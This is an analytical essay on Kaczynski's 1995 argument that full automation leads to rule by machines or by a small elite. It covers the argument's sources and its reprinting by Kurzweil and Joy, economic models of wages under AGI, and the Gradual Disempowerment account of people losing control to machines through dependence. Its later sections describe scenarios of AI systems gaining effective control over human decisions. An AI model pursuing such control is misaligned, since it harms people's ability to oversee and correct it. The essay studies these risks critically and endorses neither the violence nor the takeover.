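# Human freedom when machines do all the work: rule by machines or by a small elite

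## The argument and where it comes from

Under full automation, machines would do every productive task better or more cheaply than people, so no human work would be necessary. The best-known short account of what this would do to human freedom is a three-paragraph passage in Kaczynski's manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995). Kaczynski argued that either the machines would make the decisions or a tiny elite would control the machines, and that either way ordinary people would lose their freedom and perhaps their lives. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted the passage in a 1999 book, and the computer scientist Bill Joy reprinted it in a 2000 magazine essay. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have since developed both halves of the argument, often without citing him.

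Theodore Kaczynski, whom the press called the Unabomber, was a murderer. He concluded that people should bring industrial society down. Most of those who took the passage seriously have rejected that conclusion, but the reasoning before it can be judged separately.

### The author and the publication

Kaczynski was a Harvard-educated mathematician who lived off the grid in Lincoln, Montana. Between 1978 and 1995, his bombs killed three people and injured 23 more, according to The Nation's *What We’re Still Getting Wrong About the Unabomber*. His targets included scientists and corporate executives. In 1995, under the pen name FC, he sent a 35,000-word text to The New York Times and The Washington Post. *The Unabomber's Ethics* recounts that he threatened to intensify the killings unless they printed it. The FBI advised the newspapers to print it in the hope of identifying him, and the Post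 did so on 19 September 1995. Members of his family recognised his style of argument and went to the police. He accepted a plea bargain for life imprisonment in 1998 and died in a federal prison in 2023, apparently by suicide, according to Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023).

Kaczynski gives his own account of why he killed in paragraph 96 of the manifesto. He argues that freedom of the press is of little use to ordinary individuals because the mass of other material drowns out what they say. To make a lasting impression, he writes, "we've had to kill people".

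Kaczynski's lawyers argued, against his objections, that he was seriously mentally ill, and a defence psychiatrist provisionally diagnosed schizophrenia. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, Fleming (2024) examined the papers the FBI took from his cabin and found little support for this. Kaczynski had sought help for depression, anxiety and insomnia, but there is little evidence of psychosis or delusion. In a 1971 journal entry, he gave his motive as personal revenge on the scientific and bureaucratic establishment. Fleming concludes that he was a terrorist in the full sense, with both political and personal motives. If that is right, nobody can dismiss his manifesto as raving. He has also had imitators. UnHerd quotes Fleming on a Mexican group that began sending bombs to scientists in April 2011.

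### The cases

The argument runs from paragraph 171 to paragraph 179, and it opens with a concession. Kaczynski spends most of the manifesto on the miseries of industrial society, but here he supposes that the system survives the next several decades, gets rid of its faults and runs smoothly. He then asks what kind of system it would be. Laid out as a tree, with the fate of ordinary people on each branch, his answer looks like this:

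- Computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people, and machines do all the work (paragraph 172).
  - The machines make all their own decisions without human oversight (173). People are at the mercy of machines whose behaviour nobody can guess in advance.
  - People keep control of the machines, but a tiny elite holds the large systems (174).
    - A ruthless elite may simply kill everyone else.
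    - A humane elite may push the birth rate down, by propaganda or by psychological or biological means, until everyone else has died out.
    - A soft-hearted elite keeps everyone fed, healthy and occupied, and alters people's minds or bodies so that they can bear it.
- Computer scientists fail, and human work remains necessary (175). People of lower ability increasingly cannot find work, and those who do have work become more specialised and more docile.
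- Machines take over most work of real practical importance, and people get unimportant work to keep them busy (176). They shine one another's shoes and wait on one another's tables, and they look for dangerous outlets such as drugs and crime unless somebody engineers them to accept such a life.

In the branch called machine autonomy, machines make all their own decisions. Kaczynski describes people drifting into this situation. Decisions made by machines bring better results, so people hand over more of them, while society and its problems grow more complex. Eventually people can no longer competently make the decisions that keep the system running. The machines then have effective control, meaning the power to settle what actually happens, whoever holds formal authority. Nobody can switch them off, because everyone depends on them to stay alive. This requires neither a revolt by the machines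 nor a deliberate surrender by people, and Kaczynski expressly denies predicting either.

The elite-control scenario assumes the opposite, that people keep control of the machines. The average man still has his car and his personal computer, but a very small group controls the large systems, as Kaczynski believes it already does. He doesn't argue for this in paragraph 174, but he does in paragraph 117. When a decision affects a million people, he says, each of them has on average a one-millionth share in it, so in practice officials, executives and technical specialists decide.

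Full automation then changes two things. Better techniques give the elite more control over everybody else, and everybody else becomes superfluous, Kaczynski's word for people whose labour the economy and the state no longer need. Paragraph 119 helps explain why the second change matters. There Kaczynski claims that the system provides people with food because it could not function if everyone starved. He does not connect the two passages himself. But if the system looks after people only because it needs them, it has no reason to do so once it stops needing them, and their fate depends on the temperament of whoever is in charge. That would explain why this branch alone divides according to the character of the rulers.

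In these paragraphs of the manifesto, Kaczynski hedges nearly everything he says about human survival, but not what he says about freedom. He writes that the human race "might easily" drift into dependence and that a ruthless elite "may" decide on extermination, and he declines to guess what autonomous machines would do. He allows that people in the care of a soft-hearted elite, whose members he calls "good shepherds", may well be happy, but says they "most certainly will not be free". To test that claim, a reader has to look at what he means by freedom.

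Kaczynski also concedes, in paragraph 177, that his tree of scenarios does not cover every possibility. The scenarios are the outcomes that seem to him the most likely, and he can imagine no plausible alternative that is any more palatable. This is much weaker than a proof by cases, which works only if the list of cases is complete. Someone who describes one plausible and tolerable outcome removes his ground for despair, even without showing that he contradicts himself.

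He does call some general features overwhelmingly probable if the system lasts another 40 to 100 years, that is, until some time between 2035 and 2095. He expects that individuals will depend on large organisations more than ever, that their physical and mental qualities will to a significant extent be engineered, and that wild nature will survive only in remnants under scientific management. He thinks genetic engineering will probably have transformed human beings altogether within a few centuries. He then recommends getting rid of the whole system, in the single sentence of paragraph 179, and goes on to set out a strategy for revolution.

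### What Kaczynski means by freedom

Kaczynski's definition starts from the psychological claim that human beings have a need, "probably based in biology", which he calls the power process. It has four elements. A person must have goals, make an effort to reach them, and succeed in reaching at least some. The fourth element is autonomy, which means that the person must direct the effort. Kaczynski is less sure of this element and says that some people may not need it.

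His first illustration is a man who gets whatever he wants by wishing for it. He has power, but after some fun he grows bored, then demoralised, and may eventually become clinically depressed. Kaczynski thinks history supports this, claiming that leisured aristocracies with secure positions tended to decay, while those that had to fight for their position did not. Someone who never attains his goals also comes to harm. He dies if the goals are food and shelter, and otherwise ends up defeated or depressed.

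In paragraph 59, he sorts human drives into those that people can satisfy with minimal effort, those that take serious effort, and those that no effort will satisfy. The power process consists of satisfying the drives that take serious effort. He complains that modern society has moved food and shelter into the easy group, since most people need only hold a job and obey to get them, and has put other things, such as security, out of reach.

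Kaczynski uses the idea of a surrogate activity to answer the objection that people who need not struggle for food can find other things to strive for. A surrogate activity is one aimed at a goal that someone has set up merely in order to have a goal. To identify one, he imagines that the person had to spend most of his time and energy getting the necessities of life, through work that used his body and mind in varied and interesting ways. If he would not then feel seriously deprived by failing to reach the goal, the activity is a surrogate. Kaczynski thinks the Japanese emperor Hirohito, who became a distinguished marine biologist, would hardly have missed marine biology if he had been busy feeding himself. By this test, love and sex are not surrogate activities, but science, athletics, art, humanitarian work and the making of large fortunes mostly are. For many or most people, he says,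 surrogate activities are less satisfying than the pursuit of real goals.

In paragraph 94, Kaczynski defines freedom as the opportunity to go through the power process with real goals and without interference, manipulation or supervision from anyone, especially a large organisation. It means controlling, alone or as a member of a small group, the life-and-death matters of one's own existence, such as food, clothing, shelter and defence. Half a dozen people who agree on a goal and achieve it together are free in this sense, but a person under rigid orders is not, nor is a member of a group so large that his voice makes no difference. Anyone subject to another's power lacks freedom, "no matter how benevolently, tolerantly and permissively that power may be exercised".

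The verdict on each scenario follows almost directly from this definition. If machines are autonomous, people cannot refuse their decisions without dying, so people do not control the life-and-death matters. The shepherds hold complete power and supply every necessity without any effort from the recipients, who are left with only hobbies. If AI fails, people work under orders for large organisations. If machines do the important work and people do the rest, the people's work is a surrogate that somebody else has chosen for them.

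The difficulty with Kaczynski's definition of freedom is that it makes the citizens of every industrial democracy unfree already, as he says himself. In paragraph 95 he suggests that the subjects of New England's Indian monarchies and of Italian Renaissance dictators had more personal freedom than modern Americans, partly because their rulers had no organised police, fast communications or surveillance cameras. Voting doesn't make people free by his definition, since one vote among millions decides nothing. The loss of freedom he describes therefore comes before full automation, which adds that nobody needs the people who have suffered it. A reader who thinks present-day voters and employees are tolerably free has to restate the argument with a different idea of freedom before using it to judge what machines would change.

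The psychological evidence is thin, too. These paragraphs support the power process with only a thought experiment and some generalisations about aristocrats. Hirohito counts against the theory, as Kaczynski partly admits when he grants that not every leisured aristocrat becomes demoralised. The test for surrogate activities seems to measure urgency more than worth. A hungry man may well stop missing music, but that hardly shows that music was a substitute for something else. Kaczynski writes in paragraph 98 that nobody has enough freedom just because he says he has, since psychological controls work without people's awareness. He has a point, particularly where someone has engineered the contentment, but this reasoning also means that no survey of happy people could count against him.

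Kaczynski's clause about benevolent power is stronger than the rest. A reader can reject everything he says about effort and aristocrats and still think that a person who lives entirely at the discretion of another, however kind, is unfree.

### What he took from others

Little of this was original. Early commentators guessed at the manifesto's sources from similarities of wording, and placed Kaczynski among radical environmentalists, green anarchists or the ecological far right. Fleming had better evidence in Kaczynski's journals, drafts and letters, most of which are now at the University of Michigan. He found that the critique of technology comes mainly from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. The ideas of the power process and surrogate activities derive from the British zoologist Desmond Morris, who wrote about "survival-substitute activities", and the American psychologist Martin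 Seligman, who wrote about learned helplessness, the passivity that sets in when nothing a creature does affects what happens to it. Even the ideal of wild nature, the one thing Kaczynski really took from environmentalism, came from a historian, Roderick Nash.

Ellul's *The Technological Society* appeared in French in 1954 and in English ten years later. Kaczynski's brother David has said that Ted considered it his "bible", according to The Society Pages, where an admirer of Ellul accuses Kaczynski of egregiously misusing him. Kaczynski claimed that he had known half of what the book said before he read it. Ellul's influence is clearest in passages such as paragraph 119, where Kaczynski says that technical necessity guides the system, whatever ideology its rulers profess, and that neither capitalism nor socialism is to blame. The "system" here includes machines, methods of management and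 advertising, and the people who work by those methods.

Kaczynski and Ellul corresponded but reached different conclusions. In an essay summarised by Mosaic, Stephen Hayward judges Kaczynski's views on technology to be unoriginal but not wholly ill-founded, and points out that Ellul never became an anti-technology radical. Someone could evidently accept much of Kaczynski's diagnosis without supporting his programme or his bombings.

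Kaczynski's own contribution seems to be the way he combined existing ideas. He took from Ellul a system that follows its own requirements, extended it to the point where it no longer needs people, and judged the result by a standard of human well-being taken from popular science. The idea that people drift into dependence on machines was already old; the novelist Samuel Butler had it in the 1860s. Fleming also finds Kaczynski more single-minded than the environmentalists and anarchists who oppose technology for the sake of something else, because they could change their minds if technology came to serve that goal, and he could not.

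### From the manifesto to Wired

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in January 1999, is an optimistic book in which people approach immortality by merging with their machines. Midway through, under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge", it reprints paragraphs 172 to 174 of the manifesto. Kurzweil doesn't name their author until the next page, so readers take in the argument before they know whose it is.

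Kurzweil said in 2002 that critics had faulted his first book, from the 1980s, for paying too little attention to the dangers of technology, and that he had decided to address them in this one. On that account, he included the passage to present the downside, though he expected things to go well. In *The techies' wet-dreams* (2016), Kaczynski placed Kurzweil among people who treat highly speculative ideas about future technology as near certainties and who have drifted from science into science fiction. This is consistent with the manifesto, which only postulates intelligent machines and also considers what happens if they never arrive.

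The three-paragraph excerpt leaves out the cases in which human work survives, the admission that the list is incomplete, and the recommendation to get rid of the system. It also includes the phrase "power process" and the verdict on freedom without the sixty-odd paragraphs of definition on which both depend. Shortened this way, the argument looks tighter and more modest than it is, and appears to rest on two exhaustive alternatives and an everyday notion of freedom.

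Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. He met Kurzweil at a conference in the autumn of 1998, and Kurzweil gave him part of the book before publication. Joy's *Why the future doesn’t need us* (2000), published in Wired magazine that April, reproduces the passage in full and describes his reaction to learning who wrote it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he might easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's acts murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. Yet he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage" and felt he had to confront it.

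Joy began handing friends the book and watching their faces when they turned the page. He also showed them passages by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to succeed the human race, and found these surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski. The computer designer Danny Hillis was calmer, and told Joy that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was speaking of Kurzweil's merger of humans and robots, but his reply would not have answered Kaczynski, because paragraph 173 describes exactly this kind of gradual change to which people grow accustomed.

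Joy read the passage as a story of unintended consequences and compared it with the overuse of antibiotics, which breeds resistant bacteria. The comparison fits machine autonomy, where nobody wants the result, much better than elite control, since an elite that disposes of a superfluous population has got what it intended. Joy's own fears had little to do with an elite. He worried about robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines that can copy themselves, and about the individuals or small groups who might release them using only knowledge. He proposed that scientists give up some lines of research. His fear that too many people would have dangerous power is nearly the opposite of the fear in paragraph 174, that a small elite would have it.

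Kaczynski had only supposed that the machines would come, but Joy gave reasons to expect them. Until recently he had expected the growth of computing power to run into physical limits around 2010, but advances in molecular electronics had changed his mind. He now thought that by 2030 engineers would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day.

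## The starting assumption that machines do all the work

Machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 would not, by themselves, put everyone out of work. In paragraph 172, Kaczynski supposes that machines "can do all things better than human beings" and adds that "presumably" they will then do all the work. This inference skips two steps. First, using machines must cost less than paying people, which it may not, even for tasks that machines do superbly. Second, where machines are both better and cheaper, human work still disappears only if buyers accept the substitute and the law allows it.

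The manifesto offers no argument for either step. Economists have since studied both, and their models suggest that human work could well survive while its pay and importance decline.

### Comparative advantage and its limit

A person who is worse than a machine at everything may still be worth hiring because of comparative advantage, an idea economists first used to explain trade between countries. Two parties produce the most together when each does the work for which it gives up the least other output.

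The economics blogger Noah Smith applied this to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he wrote in 2024 and reposted two years later. In his example, one unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Suppose she would produce only $20 as an engineer. If the machine treats patients and she does the engineering, they produce $1,020 together, but if they swap jobs they produce $2,200. They therefore produce more when she treats the patients, even though the machine would produce five times as much value as she does in that job.

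This works because computing power is scarce. The machine does an hour of the doctor's work in a fifth of an hour, so a hospital could replace her by renting a fifth of a unit. While engineering firms pay $2,000 for a unit, that fifth costs $400, and nobody would spend $400 to replace $200 of work. But suppose manufacturers keep making chips until the engineering firms have all they want and the price of a unit drops to $50. The fifth now costs $10, and the hospital will not pay the doctor more than $10 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage and may still have a job, but her wage cannot stay above the price of the computing power that does the same work.

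This limit takes effect sooner with software, because people can copy it. A commenter on *What about the horses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a new human worker takes about 20 years and some $300,000 to produce, and a new AI worker about 20 minutes. But the copy needs chips to run on, and Smith thinks chips will stay scarce. He argues that a society made rich by AI will want ever more from it, so the value of AI's best uses will keep rising however much computing power there is.

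Smith does accept that the scarcity must be specific to AI. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they were still replaced because the city land and human care they needed had more profitable uses. People and AI both need energy, and if the owners of AI bid up the price of energy far enough, other people might be unable to afford food. Smith expects governments to prevent this, and now sees his post as an argument for legal limits on data centres.

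Comparative advantage does not guarantee people enough jobs or decent pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with horses, which people still keep for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

### What happens to wages in the models

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) generalizes the limit on the doctor's wage. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning that for every kind of work, some finite amount of computing power can replace a person, and that total computing power grows without bound. He does not assume that anyone automates everything, since the computing power may be worth more in other uses.

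His argument relies heavily on the distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become endlessly more valuable, for the economy to keep growing. His examples include food and energy production, science, logistics and national defence. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount without holding back growth. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

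In Restrepo's model, machines take part in all the bottleneck work in the long run, so people and machines do not specialise as they do in the doctor's case. The supply of human labour is fixed, while computing power grows. If people alone did some bottleneck task, that task would stay the same size while everything around it expanded. It would then hold back the whole economy, so it would be worth using computing power there too.

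In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck and all workers are alike, output is

Y = A(Q + cH)

Here Q is total computing power, H is the number of workers, c is the computing power that matches one worker, and A is output per unit of computing power. An extra worker adds Ac to output, so the wage in a competitive market is Ac. Labour's share of income is cH/(Q + cH). As Q grows, the wage stays constant while labour's share falls towards zero. This contradicts Smith's view that the value of computing power will keep rising. People in supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, or somebody would have done so.

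This limit is a long way off by Restrepo's own figures. He puts the capacity of all existing computers at 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the computers would match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. The world has about eight billion people. The comparison is crude, because doing a person's job may take far less computation than their whole brain performs.

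Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If a representative 1% of them moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would produce what they used to earn. If that were more than they contribute to the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy already uses its resources efficiently. The argument assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If workers in the zone also need land and energy, they have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people own land just as they own their labour, but this doesn't help people who own no land.

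Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, concentrate on how wages move along the way. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines work steadily up the ranking. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as they might because brains are finite, machines eventually reach it. If there is an endless tail of harder tasks, something always remains that only people can do. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

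| Scenario | Automation | Wages | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all | Rise for ever | Grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete | Eventually grows 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Takes off sooner |
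| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 | Wages later rise in line with it |

Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation crowds workers into fewer tasks, while investment in machines makes the remaining human tasks scarcer and more valuable. If automation outpaces investment by too much, an extra worker can become worth no more than an extra machine, even while some tasks still need people. In both AGI scenarios, wages then stay flat while output grows, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

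This collapse is compatible with Restrepo's result about total wages because the two use different baselines. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5 after full automation, a drop of nearly two thirds. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power. Korinek and Suh's workers begin in an economy where machines can already do about 61% of the tasks, which makes human labor for the rest scarce and well paid. In their basic model, too, the wage under full automation equals the wage with no automation, so workers lose only the extra pay they earned while machines couldn't do the remaining tasks.

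Faster technical progress could make up for the loss. When machines also do research in Korinek and Suh's model, wages eventually rise sharply along with output. In Restrepo's formula for automated science, wages also rise with technology. Scarce minerals or energy push wages down. When a fixed resource accounts for 10% of income, Korinek and Suh's wages peak after about ten years and fall to the return on capital after about 25, even in the business-as-usual scenario. They did not model the two effects together, so it is unclear which would be larger.

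It is also unclear whether people could live on their wages. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that the historical pattern of rising wages might not hold. He and two colleagues at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, later argued in *Life after work* that most people would be much better off anyway, noting that people also earn income from investments (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). The company has an interest in that conclusion, which depends heavily on who owns the machines.

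### Work that buyers or laws reserve for people

Some buyers may want a human to do the work even when machines can do it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses the "relational sector" as something that might stay scarce, meaning, roughly, work in which dealing with a person is part of what the customer pays for.

Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer humans if the alternative were good enough. He imagines a system that matches the world's best therapists and is available at any hour, and he asks whether parents would refuse a superhuman diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. This argument is persuasive for medicine, because the patient wants to get well. It is much less persuasive for work that people value because a human does it. Spectators at a race, for example, want to see which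 human is fastest, and computing power can't replace the runners. For such work, Restrepo's first assumption fails, and the price of computing power doesn't cap the wage.

The amount of this work would depend on who has money to spend. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people differ from horses because they own the AI and will spend the proceeds on things that other people make. If only a few people own the AI, everyone else's employment depends on what those few want to buy.

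People might also keep some physical work. According to Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist whom Joy quoted, things that people find easy, such as crossing uneven ground, can be very hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds separate costs for physical tasks to Restrepo's equations and finds that labour can keep a positive share of income even with unlimited computing power. This result requires people to keep doing some of the physical tasks, so it no longer holds if factories can make capable robots as easily as chips.

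Laws could have the same effect. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that a society reserves for people even though machines could do them, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. With enough of these jobs, wages keep growing. In one simulation, they slowed automation to the pace that was best for wages, starting around year 14 of the 20-year scenario. Wages then rose steadily instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually gave up almost all the output it could have had, a loss that would make such a rule hard to keep. They also note that if AI judges were demonstrably fairer than human ones, leaving cases to people might become untenable.

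### When automation is incomplete

In paragraph 175, Kaczynski expects that even without intelligent machines, automation of simpler tasks will leave a surplus of less able workers. He thought this surplus was already forming in 1995, because some people could not acquire the training that employers wanted. He expects those who keep their jobs to need ever more training, to become more docile, and to do narrower work on "one tiny slice of reality". He allows that the system may encourage competition, but expects very few people to reach positions of real power.

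Korinek and Suh reach a similar result when they let workers differ in skill. An ever smaller group at the top may earn ever more, while the pay of everyone machines can replace falls to the return on capital. The replaced workers in their model still work for less pay, whereas those in Kaczynski's scenario cannot find work at all.

Kaczynski may also be wrong about which jobs machines will take first. Work that is simple for a person can be hard for a machine, and Korinek and Suh note that when machines catch up with a skill, the workers who had invested most in it lose the most. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a set of projections from the AI company Anthropic, follows this pattern. In its most extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower in 2030 than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would.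 The workers Kaczynski expected to become surplus could then include more office workers than cleaners.

His prediction about narrow and docile work has less support. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* predicts that radiologists will leave routine scans to machines and spend their time on cases that need context and judgement. This suggests that automation can widen a job as well as narrow it.

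In paragraph 176, Kaczynski imagines people waiting on one another while machines do most of the important work. *We Won't be Missed* ends with a very similar picture, in which machines do the bottleneck work and people may keep hospitality, live performance and entertainment. Restrepo thinks such work could be familiar and meaningful, while Kaczynski calls it "pointless busy-work". That seems unfair to waiters, since their customers want the service.

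Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argues most human work won't be automated, but he calls this only an "intriguing possibility". He also shares some of Kaczynski's unease. He writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

Much of Kaczynski's argument therefore survives without full automation. People can come to depend on machines' decisions once machines run the supply of food, power and transport, whatever jobs people have. The danger from an elite depends less on how many people have jobs than on how many do work the elite needs. In paragraph 176, people are left with relatively unimportant work, such as waiting tables, so the elite could do without them almost as easily as under full automation. In paragraph 175, the system still needs many people, who keep some leverage because they can refuse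 to work, but the surplus workers have no such leverage.

### Where things stand in late 2026

AI companies say AI now does much of their programming. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both companies based these claims on their own measurements. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues independently tested AI agents on questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who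 had written the papers rejected both results.

The effects on business are smaller. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

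In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* In August 2026, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement, but found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers. If AI is the cause, it has so far reduced employment among inexperienced workers, who are not the same group as the low-ability workers Kaczynski wrote about.

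One view is that the rest of the economy will soon catch up with the laboratories. Anthropic estimates that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A slower view is that making AI reliable and reorganising firms around it will take decades. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century, though the institute says recent benchmark results suggest such experts are substantially underestimating progress. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where AI makes GDP 32% higher by 2030, workers are still moving from cognitive occupations into others. That would be a huge upheaval, but it is closer to the situation in paragraph 175 than to full automation.

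## How control could pass to machines through dependence

In paragraph 173 of the manifesto, Kaczynski describes a drift into dependence on machines' decisions. This drift does not need full automation, because it can happen while most people still have jobs. He offers it as an answer to anyone who thinks the human race would never be foolish enough to hand over all its power to machines. Control could pass to machines without people deliberately surrendering it or the machines revolting, if people keep accepting help that is better than what they could manage alone.

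### The steps of the drift

The argument in paragraph 173 has four steps:

1. Machines make better decisions than people, so people delegate more to them.
2. Society becomes more complex and the machines more intelligent.
3. The decisions become too complex for people to make intelligently.
4. Switching the machines off "would amount to suicide", so people have to accept the machines' decisions.

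Dependence on machines can begin with good decisions. Suppose a hospital lets software schedule its operating theatres because more patients then get treated. The hospital is right to do this, and other hospitals are right to copy it. A critic who wanted to stop the drift toward dependence would have trouble naming one decision to delegate that people should have refused.

Kaczynski doesn't explain why society keeps getting more complex, but delegating decisions to machines may be one cause. Once software schedules a hospital's operating theatres, the hospital can run a timetable too tight for any human scheduler to manage. Delegation then speeds up the point at which people can no longer make the decisions themselves, and going back to human schedulers means giving up the timetable as well as the software.

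The third step is weaker than it looks, because people can often judge a decision they could not have made. A patient can't operate on his own knee, but he knows whether it still hurts a year later. Judging by results works well when the results come soon and people can compare them with something. It works badly for a pension system or a national energy plan, where the harm from a bad decision may take thirty years to show and nobody sees what the alternative would have done. For decisions like these, people might have to ask another machine whether the first one was right. Kaczynski needs the stronger claim that people can no longer judge the decisions, which is plausible only for some of them.

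People can depend on machines in general and still replace a particular one. The fourth step overlooks this because it treats "the machine" as a single thing that people either leave on or switch off. A company that distrusts its software can buy different software, just as a patient who distrusts a doctor can find another one. Dependence gives control to particular machines only if people can't tell which ones decide badly, or if all the available ones have the same fault. The fourth step therefore relies on the third, since people who could still judge the machines would keep a good deal of control over them, even if they could never do without them.

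### Butler's "Book of the Machines"

The novelist Samuel Butler first wrote about this kind of dependence in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper and developed the idea in his satire *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator visits a country whose people destroyed their advanced machines centuries ago and translates the treatise that persuaded them, "The Book of the Machines". Its fictional author argues that machines are evolving much faster than animals ever did, and that people already spend their lives tending them. He says that people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every tool and all knowledge of mechanics. He writes that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", and he expects no revolt because the change will be too slow for anyone to take offence at it.

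It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this. He has a second Erewhonian writer reply that machines are only extra limbs that make people more capable. The first writer wins the argument, and the Erewhonians get rid of every machine invented in the previous 271 years, which is close to what Kaczynski recommends.

Kaczynski's version differs from Butler's mainly in what people depend on the machines for. Butler was writing about steam engines, which did physical work and made no decisions. A society that can't live without steam engines still decides where the trains go, so Butler had to speculate that machines might one day become conscious to explain how they could control people. In Kaczynski's version, people let machines make the decisions, so the machines could have effective control without being conscious or wanting anything.

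Paragraph 173 also omits the pressure of competition, which Butler included. In the treatise, anyone who stops promoting better machines falls behind competitors and may die as a result. Kaczynski's people delegate to machines only because the results are better, so the paragraph doesn't explain why they would continue if the results became worse.

### When switching off stops being worthwhile

A small calculation shows how a society could pass the point of no return without choosing to. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that machines make decisions which will do harm worth 20% of a year's output unless people switch them off. Switching off costs 2% of a year's output at first. The cost doubles every four years, as experienced staff retire and organisations scrap their old equipment. After t years, the cost as a percentage of a year's output is

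C(t) = 2 × 2^(t/4)

| Years from the start | Cost of switching off | Harm from leaving the machines on | Worth switching off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% | Yes |
| 4 | 4% | 20% | Yes |
| 8 | 8% | 20% | Yes |
| 12 | 16% | 20% | Yes |
| 16 | 32% | 20% | No |

The two are equal when 2^(t/4) = 10, which happens after about 13 years, a date nobody chose. The machines are no more harmful in year 14 than in year 12, and people care about the harm just as much, but by year 14 they are better off tolerating it.

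Switching the machines off in year 14 would still be nothing like suicide, because the loss would reach a whole year's output only after about 23 years. People could therefore lose any good reason to switch them off a decade before reaching the stage that Kaczynski describes.

Doubling the harm from the machines' mistakes to 40% gives people twice the reason to switch them off, but it postpones the date by only four years. If the cost doubles every eight years instead of every four, the date comes after nearly 27 years. In this example, then, keeping the means to do without the machines, such as trained staff and working manual systems, gains people more time than doubling the harm does.

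The example also shows a gap in Kaczynski's argument. Switching off the machines is clearly worthwhile for 13 years, so he needs to explain why nobody does it. People may not notice the harm until late, or those who would bear the burden of switching off may not be the ones who suffer most of the harm.

### Gradual disempowerment

The fullest modern version of the argument relies heavily on the second possibility. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture by small steps, without any sudden seizure of power by machines. They make six claims:

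1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing about these systems guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way in two ways. They act explicitly, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy, and they also have an implicit influence because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
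4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If all this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

The implicit influence, which is less familiar, comes from earning and spending money. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee even though the farmers, hauliers and baristas involved have no particular concern for her. They do it for the money, and she has money because somebody pays her for useful work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and that for over a century about 60% of its output has gone to pay for labour. People make most of the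 goods and also buy most of them, so the economy mostly produces things that people want. If AI does the work, the wages stop, and most people lose their means of influencing what the economy produces.

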